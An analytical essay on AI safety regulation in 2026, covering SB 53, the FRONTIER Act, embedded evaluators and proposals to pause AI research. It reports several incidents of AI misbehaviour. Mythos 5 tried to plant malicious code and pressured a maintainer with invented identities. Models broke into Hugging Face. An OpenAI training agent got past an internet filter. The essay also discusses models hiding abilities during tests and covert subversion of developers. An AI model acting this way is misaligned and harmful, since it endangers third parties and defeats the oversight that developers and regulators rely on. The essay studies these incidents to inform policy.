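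The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. On the security of model parameters, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero might still have guarded its parameters well and said nothing about it, possibly for good reasons, but the public had no way of knowing whether it had kept its promise.

A later study, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, 2025), graded the frameworks of 12 companies, which laws such as SB 53 now rely on. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

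Standards borrowed from older industries may not all suit AI, so the absolute scores deserve some skepticism. The gap between 35% and 52% is more informative because it compares companies only with what one of their competitors already does. The gap also shows a limit of SB 53, which requires companies to keep their promises but barely controls what they promise, so a developer that has promised little can comply easily.

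Voluntary access for government testers has also proved unreliable. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays a Financial Times report, Britain's AISI did not get to test it first. It was the first Anthropic model that AISI had missed, although similar American organizations had access.

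It isn't publicly known why Anthropic refused Britain access to its new AI model, and the company declined to comment. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports that some British officials suspected the US administration had asked for the refusal, but this is unconfirmed. The export controls in June make it at least plausible, and if it is true, Anthropic had less choice than the headlines suggested. OpenAI gave AISI its new model, GPT-6 Astra, before release that same month.

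Anthropic and AISI also published a review in October of an incident from July, when Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project during a test and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. Kumari reports that Anthropic restarted the model many times from a particular point in the record of the test. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI also found that the model often continued after being told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test.

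A regulator would want this kind of evidence before a model's release, but it came three months after the incident. No British law would have let AISI demand access to Mythos 5.1. The European Commission can order access to a model only if the model is on the European market, which is doubtful for one that only American partners could use at first.

### What the rules have cost

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed SB 53, wrote that the law would make developers spend significant time and resources on "hypothetical risks" instead of demonstrable harms, the Los Angeles Times reported when Newsom signed it. The group also warned that start-ups might build elsewhere. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that also opposed the law, thought it could slow innovation and strengthen the largest companies, according to *California becomes first state to require AI companies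 to disclose safety protocols* (Jacobs, 2025).

The first prediction is now harder to defend as worded, because the harms became less hypothetical within a year. It could still be right about the resources, but nobody has published a figure for the staff time that the frameworks and quarterly summaries take, or for experiments that companies delayed because of them.

The text of SB 53 gives some reason to doubt the second prediction. A start-up that trains smaller models has no duties as a developer under the law. A start-up that crosses the computation threshold but has revenue below $500 million has a few duties, with no penalties for violating them. The warning is more plausible as a concern about what California might do next.

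Investment figures don't show an exodus either. The Los Angeles Times cites an August study that found California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, at least three times as much as all other states combined. But half of that was linked to two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Funding for small firms could have fallen despite the large total, and nobody can say what the total would have been without the law.

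Europe's exemption should keep the direct burden on academic research low. The indirect effect is unknown, but a company that expects heavy obligations at release may drop a project while it is still research. Researchers measured a similar effect after the American limits on stem cell funding, but they needed years of published papers, and most frontier AI research is never published.

### California's second attempt

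California began reconsidering its rules before it had a full year of data. In September Governor Newsom signed one law that sets up a system to certify independent bodies to assess AI models, and another that creates a register of AI auditors. Later that month he asked state agencies to recommend stronger rules. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had worked to defeat their developers' security.

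The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November, two days after the lawsuit. Four outside experts advised on it, including Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal systems for AI. The blogger thezvi called it "excellent". In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin considers it much stronger than anything a government had proposed before.

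Many of its recommendations correspond to particular weaknesses in SB 53. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says that the state, and no longer the companies, should set the baseline standards, and that independent testing should cover training and development as well as release. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report would also:

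- widen the range of incidents that companies must report, and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours;
- make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development;
- extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

It also proposes powers to shut down models in an emergency and to limit recursive self-improvement. None of this was law in early December, and Wiblin notes that the legislature was due back on the 7th. Newsom has political reasons to look tough on AI, since he is widely expected to run for president. But the criticisms of SB 53 hold regardless of his motives, because anyone can check them against the text.

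The report also considers how to keep auditors independent, since an auditor has a reason not to offend a company that chooses and pays it. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that they will be invited back. The report suggests that state officials could assign auditors to companies, and that the state should license auditors and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence or expertise. It also proposes a surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. This would give researchers outside the large companies more computing power, which many would need to check the companies' claims themselves.

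## Can rules start weak and tighten as knowledge grows?

California's officials recommended a stronger law before the first annual report under SB 53 had appeared. A legislature can also plan for such changes from the start by passing a modest rule that specifies how officials will gather evidence and revise the rule. Policy researchers call this adaptive regulation. It can avoid both a strict rule based on guesswork and a rule that comes too late, provided officials make the revisions before the harm occurs.

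### How often planned reviews change a rule

In 2010 Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen surveyed American health, safety and environmental regulation for what they called planned adaptation. To qualify, an agency had to commit in advance to reconsidering a rule and make a systematic effort to produce new evidence for the review. They found few clear examples. Many laws set a review date, but that alone did not meet the second requirement.

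Agencies also miss review deadlines. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years. That schedule called for nine reviews of the ozone limit by the end of 2020, and the agency completed six. Three tightened the limit, one loosened it, and two left it unchanged. The limit on lead in the air stayed the same for 30 years, until a lawsuit forced a review and the agency cut it by 90% in 2008. Two pollutants are too few to generalize to all regulation, but these reviews had a legal deadline and a large body of research behind them, so they may well have gone better than most.

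The gene-splicing guidelines and the ozone treaty both changed within about three years, helped by standing groups of experts who assessed new findings. Air safety rules rely less on scheduled reviews. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and sends recommendations to a separate agency that writes the rules. AI incidents could prompt revisions in the same way, but regulators would be learning from accidents, so this method suits only dangers that start small.

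### What a delay costs

Suppose the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every d months, and officials take T months to revise a rule. By the time they finish, the task length has grown by a factor of

2^(T/d).

Suppose the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles every four months. If a rule takes 24 months to revise, task length will grow 64-fold in that time, compared with 2.8-fold if revision takes six months. A rule written for agents that can work alone for an hour may make little sense for agents that can work alone for more than a week, even though a task 64 times as long isn't 64 times as dangerous.

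| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 24 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original trend | 11-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 5 months | OpenAI's agents on real work, March to October 2026 (rough) | 28-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 4 months | METR's chart before November 2026 | 64-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 3.6 months | METR's results of November 2026, as reported | 102-fold | 3.2-fold |

The problem is therefore somewhat worse by the newest measurements than by the four-month figure. Doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, the rate in the title of *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay on METR's January update. The essay predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, as developers run out of room to shift more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The November results show no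 such slowdown yet.

The data from real work are less alarming. The five-month figure comes from fitting a simple curve to the success rates that OpenAI published for its agents. The curve suggests that the longest task they completed half the time took a person about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This estimate is crude because it uses only two data points for each month. Naam found that the length of real OpenAI tasks that agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. A rule about agents that companies can rely on may therefore become outdated more slowly than a rule about agents that only sometimes succeed, though even the less reliable agents can break into a company.

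T also includes the time it takes to notice a change. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that measurements may appear some time after a model's release, or never, because METR has limited capacity. The measurements are also noisy. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13, about the growth expected from 13 months of the current trend.

Better forecasts would help officials choose a review date, but experts struggle to make them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher already considered forecasts for software engineering from only a month earlier much too conservative. When those forecasts were made, the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, and the older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

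### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment, made by a developer or written into law, pairs a trigger, usually a capability threshold, with a safeguard. Because the response is settled in advance, nobody has to write a new rule when the evidence arrives. For example, if a model could guide someone with basic scientific training through making a biological weapon, the developer must block such requests and protect the model's parameters from theft. People who disagree about whether that ability is two years away or twenty can accept the same commitment, because it requires little of the developer until tests show that the ability is near.

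The trigger has to come well before the danger, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose that agents able to do a month of human work, about 160 hours, would be dangerous without a safeguard that takes six months to build, and that the developer tests its models every three months. A model could pass the trigger just after a test, so the developer has to allow nine months. If the horizon, the length of task that agents can do, doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 5.7-fold in that time, so the trigger has to be at 28 hours. Allowing for the 2.3-fold error in METR's horizons that ErnestScribbler considered would lower it to about 12 hours.

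According to Lee, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A cautious developer would have had to start building a safeguard then against agents that could do a month of work. A trigger set that early will produce false alarms, and a company under pressure from competitors will be tempted to ignore them.

In 2023 Anthropic made its best-known commitment, a promise to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. A new version of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports.

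Anthropic may have made the change in good faith. A company that expects a less careful rival to take its place may think that pausing alone would make the world less safe, and policies are supposed to change with new knowledge. But the new condition removes the pause in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners, and people who had relied on the promise could not stop Anthropic from withdrawing it. Voluntary commitments are still useful for working out which safeguards suit which AI abilities, and a legislature can copy the combinations that prove workable.

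Under a voluntary policy, the developer also decides whether a model has passed the trigger. After METR published its report on the pace of research at Anthropic, Ajeya Cotra of METR compared it with Anthropic's policy. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as writing that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already, but her opinion doesn't bind the company. The evidence may also be too weak to show whether the threshold was crossed, since METR put the speed-up at anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the threshold were a doubling of the earlier pace, that range would include values both below and above it.

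When the evidence doesn't settle whether a model has passed the trigger, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. A developer can assume that the model has passed it until tests show otherwise, much as Anthropic did when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4. This gives some protection if a dangerous ability appears before anyone can demonstrate it, but it causes more false alarms and doesn't help against a danger that nobody thought to write a trigger for.

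### Licensed verifiers

Independent verification would take part of this decision away from the developer. The fullest proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It sets different rules for two groups of large developers, based on their revenue and spending over the previous three years. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check that they follow it. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough. SB 53 doesn't require an auditor or a verifier.

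A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Each applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for its tests and for keeping them up to date. The bill doesn't prescribe the tests. King praises this flexibility in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* because Congress would not have to write detailed technical standards into law. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of verification, argues that competing verifiers would improve their methods and that the government could revoke the licence of one whose work failed in practice.

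Verifiers would have to apply an outcome standard, which a developer would meet by reducing the danger enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the expected harm from a catastrophe. That comparison requires a probability of catastrophe, which nobody can yet estimate reliably, so two honest verifiers could study the same records and reach opposite conclusions. Because the developer would choose its own verifier, it would have a reason to hire the more optimistic one.

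The main check on an overoptimistic verifier is the threat of losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved failed the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The verifier could also lose its licence for using obsolete methods. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. Fathom describes verifiers under the bill as accountable for real-world outcomes, which is true of their licences, but their financial liability would be very limited.

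The bill would give verifiers much of the information that outsiders now lack. Verifiers could see unredacted records and have access to staff and systems, and their work would cover internal use. They would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. They would have seven days to report new information that undermined an earlier conclusion.

Other parts of the bill adapt more slowly. The Under Secretary would have to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year, but the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending only every two years. A new threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which would let the government release smaller developers from the law as the frontier advances. Tightening the rule to cover an efficient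 developer such as Moonshot, whose Kimi K2.5 used far less computation than the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, would require a new act of Congress.

Verification would also start late. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Even if that licence came on the day the rules appeared, a developer could wait until about 18 months after the bill became law to hire one. At the latest doubling rate, the time horizon would grow 32-fold over those 18 months.

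### Emergency orders

The bill relies on the Commerce Secretary for faster action. A verifier that thinks a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation could cost up to $10 million per day.

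These expiry dates make a needless restriction less likely to persist. In the worked example, a restriction on dangerous research was better than waiting if it had less than about a 5.6% chance of persisting. An order that ends after 90 days may well meet that condition, though a nervous Secretary could keep renewing it.

The requirement of imminence is harder to satisfy. The Secretary would have to find that a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as SB 53 does, is present or impending. If a model can recognise tests and hide an ability, the Secretary might have no basis for a finding until the harm had begun. An order would also do little about a model whose stolen parameters were already circulating abroad. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

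The bill would require developers to report incidents, which would provide some earlier warning. A developer would have to report losing control of a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, whereas California requires such a report only after a death or injury. The government could then order a new assessment by a verifier.

The emergency power would still depend on one official, the Secretary, whom the president can dismiss. According to Trahan's office, these orders would be the federal government's only way to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so if the Secretary refused to act, no other agency could do so on that ground. The office meant to supply the expertise may also be weak, a concern *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* raises in its title.

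None of this is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Bills expire when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce a new version.

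### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can start sooner because they don't require a law. They are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its models, data and staff. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic committed to such a programme, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

METR's investigation at Anthropic that autumn shows how inside access can help evaluators interpret a company's figures. Infobae reports that in informal polls on the company's Slack, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR, which also had the company's records, treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount. An outsider who saw only the poll figure might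 have thought recursive self-improvement had arrived.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Their tasks, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe them, differ considerably:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
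- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run, and the two have provisionally agreed on a later test of the company's monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how well its models behave after the later stages of training.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems.

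Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Six of its people will work with OpenAI for four months and produce two public reports. They will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI will provide selected models, including unreleased ones, along with training data, records of flagged behaviour and computing power for Apollo's own tests.

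OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. It can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This arrangement is better than a secret veto because the public would at least know that something was missing. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* adds that OpenAI can limit access for security, technical or intellectual property reasons.

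Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objecting that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Under that rule, an employee who wanted to report a manager's decision would probably stay silent.

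Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He may have a grievance, but he had also been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, so he knows what such work requires. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

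Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but concludes they don't meet Altman's commitment. He is most doubtful about Goodfire, whose role looks to him much like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire might still sell itself to OpenAI one day, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

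The agreements could be a reasonable first step if access grows with experience, as OpenAI says it will. But OpenAI controls whether that happens. It also chose the assessors and the questions, and it can let the agreements lapse. METR has more freedom than the other assessors in one respect, because it can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. It could follow up an unexpected sign of danger there, but not necessarily one elsewhere in the company.

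An embedded evaluator may see a danger months before the public does, but the agreements contain no if-then trigger that would oblige OpenAI to act on a finding. Apollo's reports will follow four months of work, long enough for the time horizon to double at the latest rate, so they may describe models that OpenAI has already replaced. No law lets the assessors stop a training run, so if they found an urgent problem and OpenAI disagreed, the company would decide whether to continue. The FRONTIER Act would require its verifiers to report such a disagreement to the government within three days if they believed that a catastrophe was imminent.

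## Should some AI research stop until more is known?

An assessor inside OpenAI can't stop a training run, and the FRONTIER Act would let the government do so only when a catastrophe was imminent. Some people want part of the research to stop before anyone can show that it is dangerous. Their proposals differ on which research should stop and under what conditions it could resume.

| Proposal | Main example | What would stop | When it would end |
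|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pause | Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After six months or more |
| Conditional halt | Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Permanent ban | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Development and release of superintelligence | Never |
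| Managed slowing | Dario Amodei's essays, September and November 2026 | Nothing completely, but advances would wait for safety checks | No set date |

### From a pause to a speed limit

Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Wozniak were among those who signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender objected that the letter ignored present misuse and focused on hypothetical threats. No leading developer agreed to the pause. The signatories wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety protocols, but the pause could have ended before the protocols were finished. The biologists who stopped some of their experiments in 1974, by contrast, had planned a meeting to decide what to do next.

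In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers would have had little use for the time gained from a pause in 2023. The models of that year couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

The October 2025 statement set conditions instead of a fixed period. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. They didn't specify how to measure either, so a few determined dissenters could prolong the halt for decades, or a government in a hurry could declare a consensus that didn't exist.

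In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but it does not call for a slowdown. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such tools before the government got involved. The request was modest enough that people who disagree about slowing down could sign it, and their signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

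Amodei went further in September and called for slower progress, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, and he gave no calculation for it. Under his proposal, developers would take the time they needed to make models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The proposal did not involve halting training.

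On 30 November he turned this into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists what they would involve:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models;
- embedded evaluators;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to build its successor;
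- safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing its models further.

The waiting period is the most unusual of these. If each new model helps build the next, a developer that had to wait 90 days each time could complete at most about four rounds a year, and one that had to wait 60 days about six. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei has said could grow. That would allow up to 26 rounds a year. Two more weeks make little difference if a round takes four months today, but they would matter much more if AI cut a round to a few weeks.

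Even then, it would limit the number of rounds but not how much each model improved on the last. The developer could also keep using the previous model while it waited. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waits too short and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. He said its lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only if they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now wants federal law to be mostly a minimum that states can exceed, according to a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Bullock suggested writing a strong bill based on the essay to see whether Anthropic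 supports it.

### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would cover

News reports disagree about when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill. MeriTalk gives 3 September, but on 16 September WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills that lawmakers had announced but not formally introduced. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the two unveiled the bill, which didn't yet have a number, on 23 September. They therefore announced the bill on 3 September, and 23 September is the better date for the bill itself.

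*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary, defines superintelligence as an AI system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* describes a ban on systems that exceed human ability, but the summary uses the word "match", so a system that only equals people would be illegal too.

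Whether existing models meet the first definition depends on which humans they have to match. If the standard is an average adult, the leading models probably meet it, since they can write, translate, program and solve mathematical problems at least as well as most people. If the standard is an expert, the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's o3 beat most expert virologists on a test, but the company's agents failed most of their longer tasks in October. The phrase "easily be modified" also widens the definition, because developers can often improve a model by giving it better tools or a little more training.

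Existing models probably don't meet the second definition. METR judged that agents built on them could not yet defend a large rogue deployment, and disempowering humanity would be far harder.

According to Roll Call, the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Read literally, this would ban current models, since METR has seen them deceive humans. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, so he presumably doesn't intend this. But the bill carries prison sentences, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

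The October 2025 statement avoided this problem by describing superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. No current model fits that description. But a developer might not recognise such a system until after building it.

The bill would pause advanced AI development until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was ready to regulate it. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. Because the pause would depend on the department's readiness, it could end before scientists understood the risks any better. If Congress was slow to fund the department, the pause could also continue for years after scientists had come to understand the risks better.

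The Los Angeles Times considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again in January. The Democrats' gains in November may help. But not every group that worries about superintelligence wants a ban. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

### Why stop?

The most direct argument for stopping is that some harm would be permanent. In the worked example, immediate restriction became better than monitoring once the possible loss was about four times the original figure, and people who fear human extinction would put the loss far higher. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, supported the Sanders bill because he thinks an "existential catastrophe" is the most likely outcome of the present course. Such estimates are personal judgements,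 as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but so is the view that the risk is small enough to continue.

A halt would also give researchers time to make AI safer. Amodei believes even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He wants slower development, not a halt, but his argument depends on outsiders being able to tell when a model is safe enough to continue. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think nobody can do this reliably. They warn that case-by-case approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them. If they are right, an attempt to slow development safely would fail at its most important step. But a conditional halt has a similar weakness, because someone must eventually decide that it is safe to resume.

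Supporters of a halt also argue that stopping will get harder. People still direct AI research today, so a company's managers can decide what to switch off. If AI systems did most of the research, staff might not understand it well enough to tell which parts were dangerous. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, compared AI building better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a government that took six months to decide would also allow as much progress as 8 to 18 months brought a year earlier. This is a good argument for preparing a halt early, but it doesn't show that the halt should begin now or cover all AI research. A legislature could restrict only the use of AI to build more capable AI, as Amodei's waiting period would.

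### What would a halt cost?

Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it would delay AI's benefits. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Supporters of a halt can reply that doctors and scientists could still use existing models, including in many ways that people haven't tried yet, and that humanity could make up for lost time after a halt but could not recover from extinction. Even if a halt is justified, though, some patients would die who would otherwise have lived.

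He also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Developers of open-weight models are only months behind, so a halt in one country might mostly change who leads. Casar acknowledges that some people oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders would seek such an agreement and cites the nuclear treaty Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. Sanders's reply is sound in principle, but his bill would start the American pause without waiting for China.

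A more technical objection is that available computing power could keep growing during a halt, making the next model a bigger jump from the last. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every six months and a halt lasts a year. When it ends, developers can train a model with four times as much computation as the last one. That alone wouldn't produce a powerful model sooner than if there had been no halt. But developers would have skipped the intermediate models, which might have revealed a problem while it was still small. The jump would be larger if people had also kept improving algorithms during the halt.

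The remedy is to plan how the halt will end as well as how it will start, for example by limiting how much larger each new training run can be than the last. In Gan's model, the extra computing power is an advantage because it frees chips for safety research. The extra power is dangerous mainly if every company can use it at once to catch up with its rivals.

Finally, a halt could slow learning about how AI behaves in practice. If developers had stopped permanently at GPT-4, nobody would have seen how large groups of agents cooperate. This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Amodei, who argues for slowing down, calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into building AI well. If so, researchers could learn from them for some time without training more capable ones. This undermines one of the main objections to a temporary stop, but not Amodei's objections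 about China and the benefits of AI.

### What the companies' own pauses showed

In the summer and autumn of 2026, two companies halted parts of their research. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after its models broke into Hugging Face. The pause covered reinforcement learning for models the company meant to release and lasted a little over two weeks. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, while it put new guardrails in place, and restarted it on 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

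Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted cyber tests run by outsiders and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused some research again in September. It reported that on the 20th an agent in a training run had got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The company ended that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By early December GPT-6.2 Astra was available, as thezvi noted, so OpenAI must have lifted at least part of the pause.

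These pauses show that a leading company can stop important work at short notice without losing its place at the frontier. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of a long halt. Each pause was short, and each company chose what to stop, so it could continue its most valuable projects. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused at about the same time, so neither was paused for long while its closest rival worked at full speed.

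The pauses are weak evidence that a few weeks are enough to make research safe. OpenAI's September incident happened about three weeks after the company restarted its largest run. The new guardrails evidently still left the agent a way out, although they may have helped the company catch it sooner. In each case, the company also decided when its safeguards were good enough, without needing outside approval.

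By the end of November, Anthropic had also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. This is closer to what Amodei proposes for everyone, because the company chose the delay before the model existed. But Anthropic can end the delay at any time, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of it a purely commercial schedule would have included.

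Musk supported Amodei's call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers but would not have prevented the summer's break-ins, which happened during tests.

### How could anyone check?

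A company that halts its own work can use its own records to confirm that the work has stopped. In an international halt, each government would need to know that the others were not training forbidden models in known or hidden data centres. Hardware is much easier to check than the work people do on it.

| What inspectors would check | Means available | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of advanced chips | Sales records, customs data, visits | Smuggled chips |
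| Large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use | Work split between many small sites |
| Training at known sites | Computing records, inspectors on site | Training disguised as service to customers |
| Use of AI to do AI research | Embedded evaluators, staff who report violations | Almost invisible from outside |
| New algorithms | Almost none | Small experiments look like ordinary computing |

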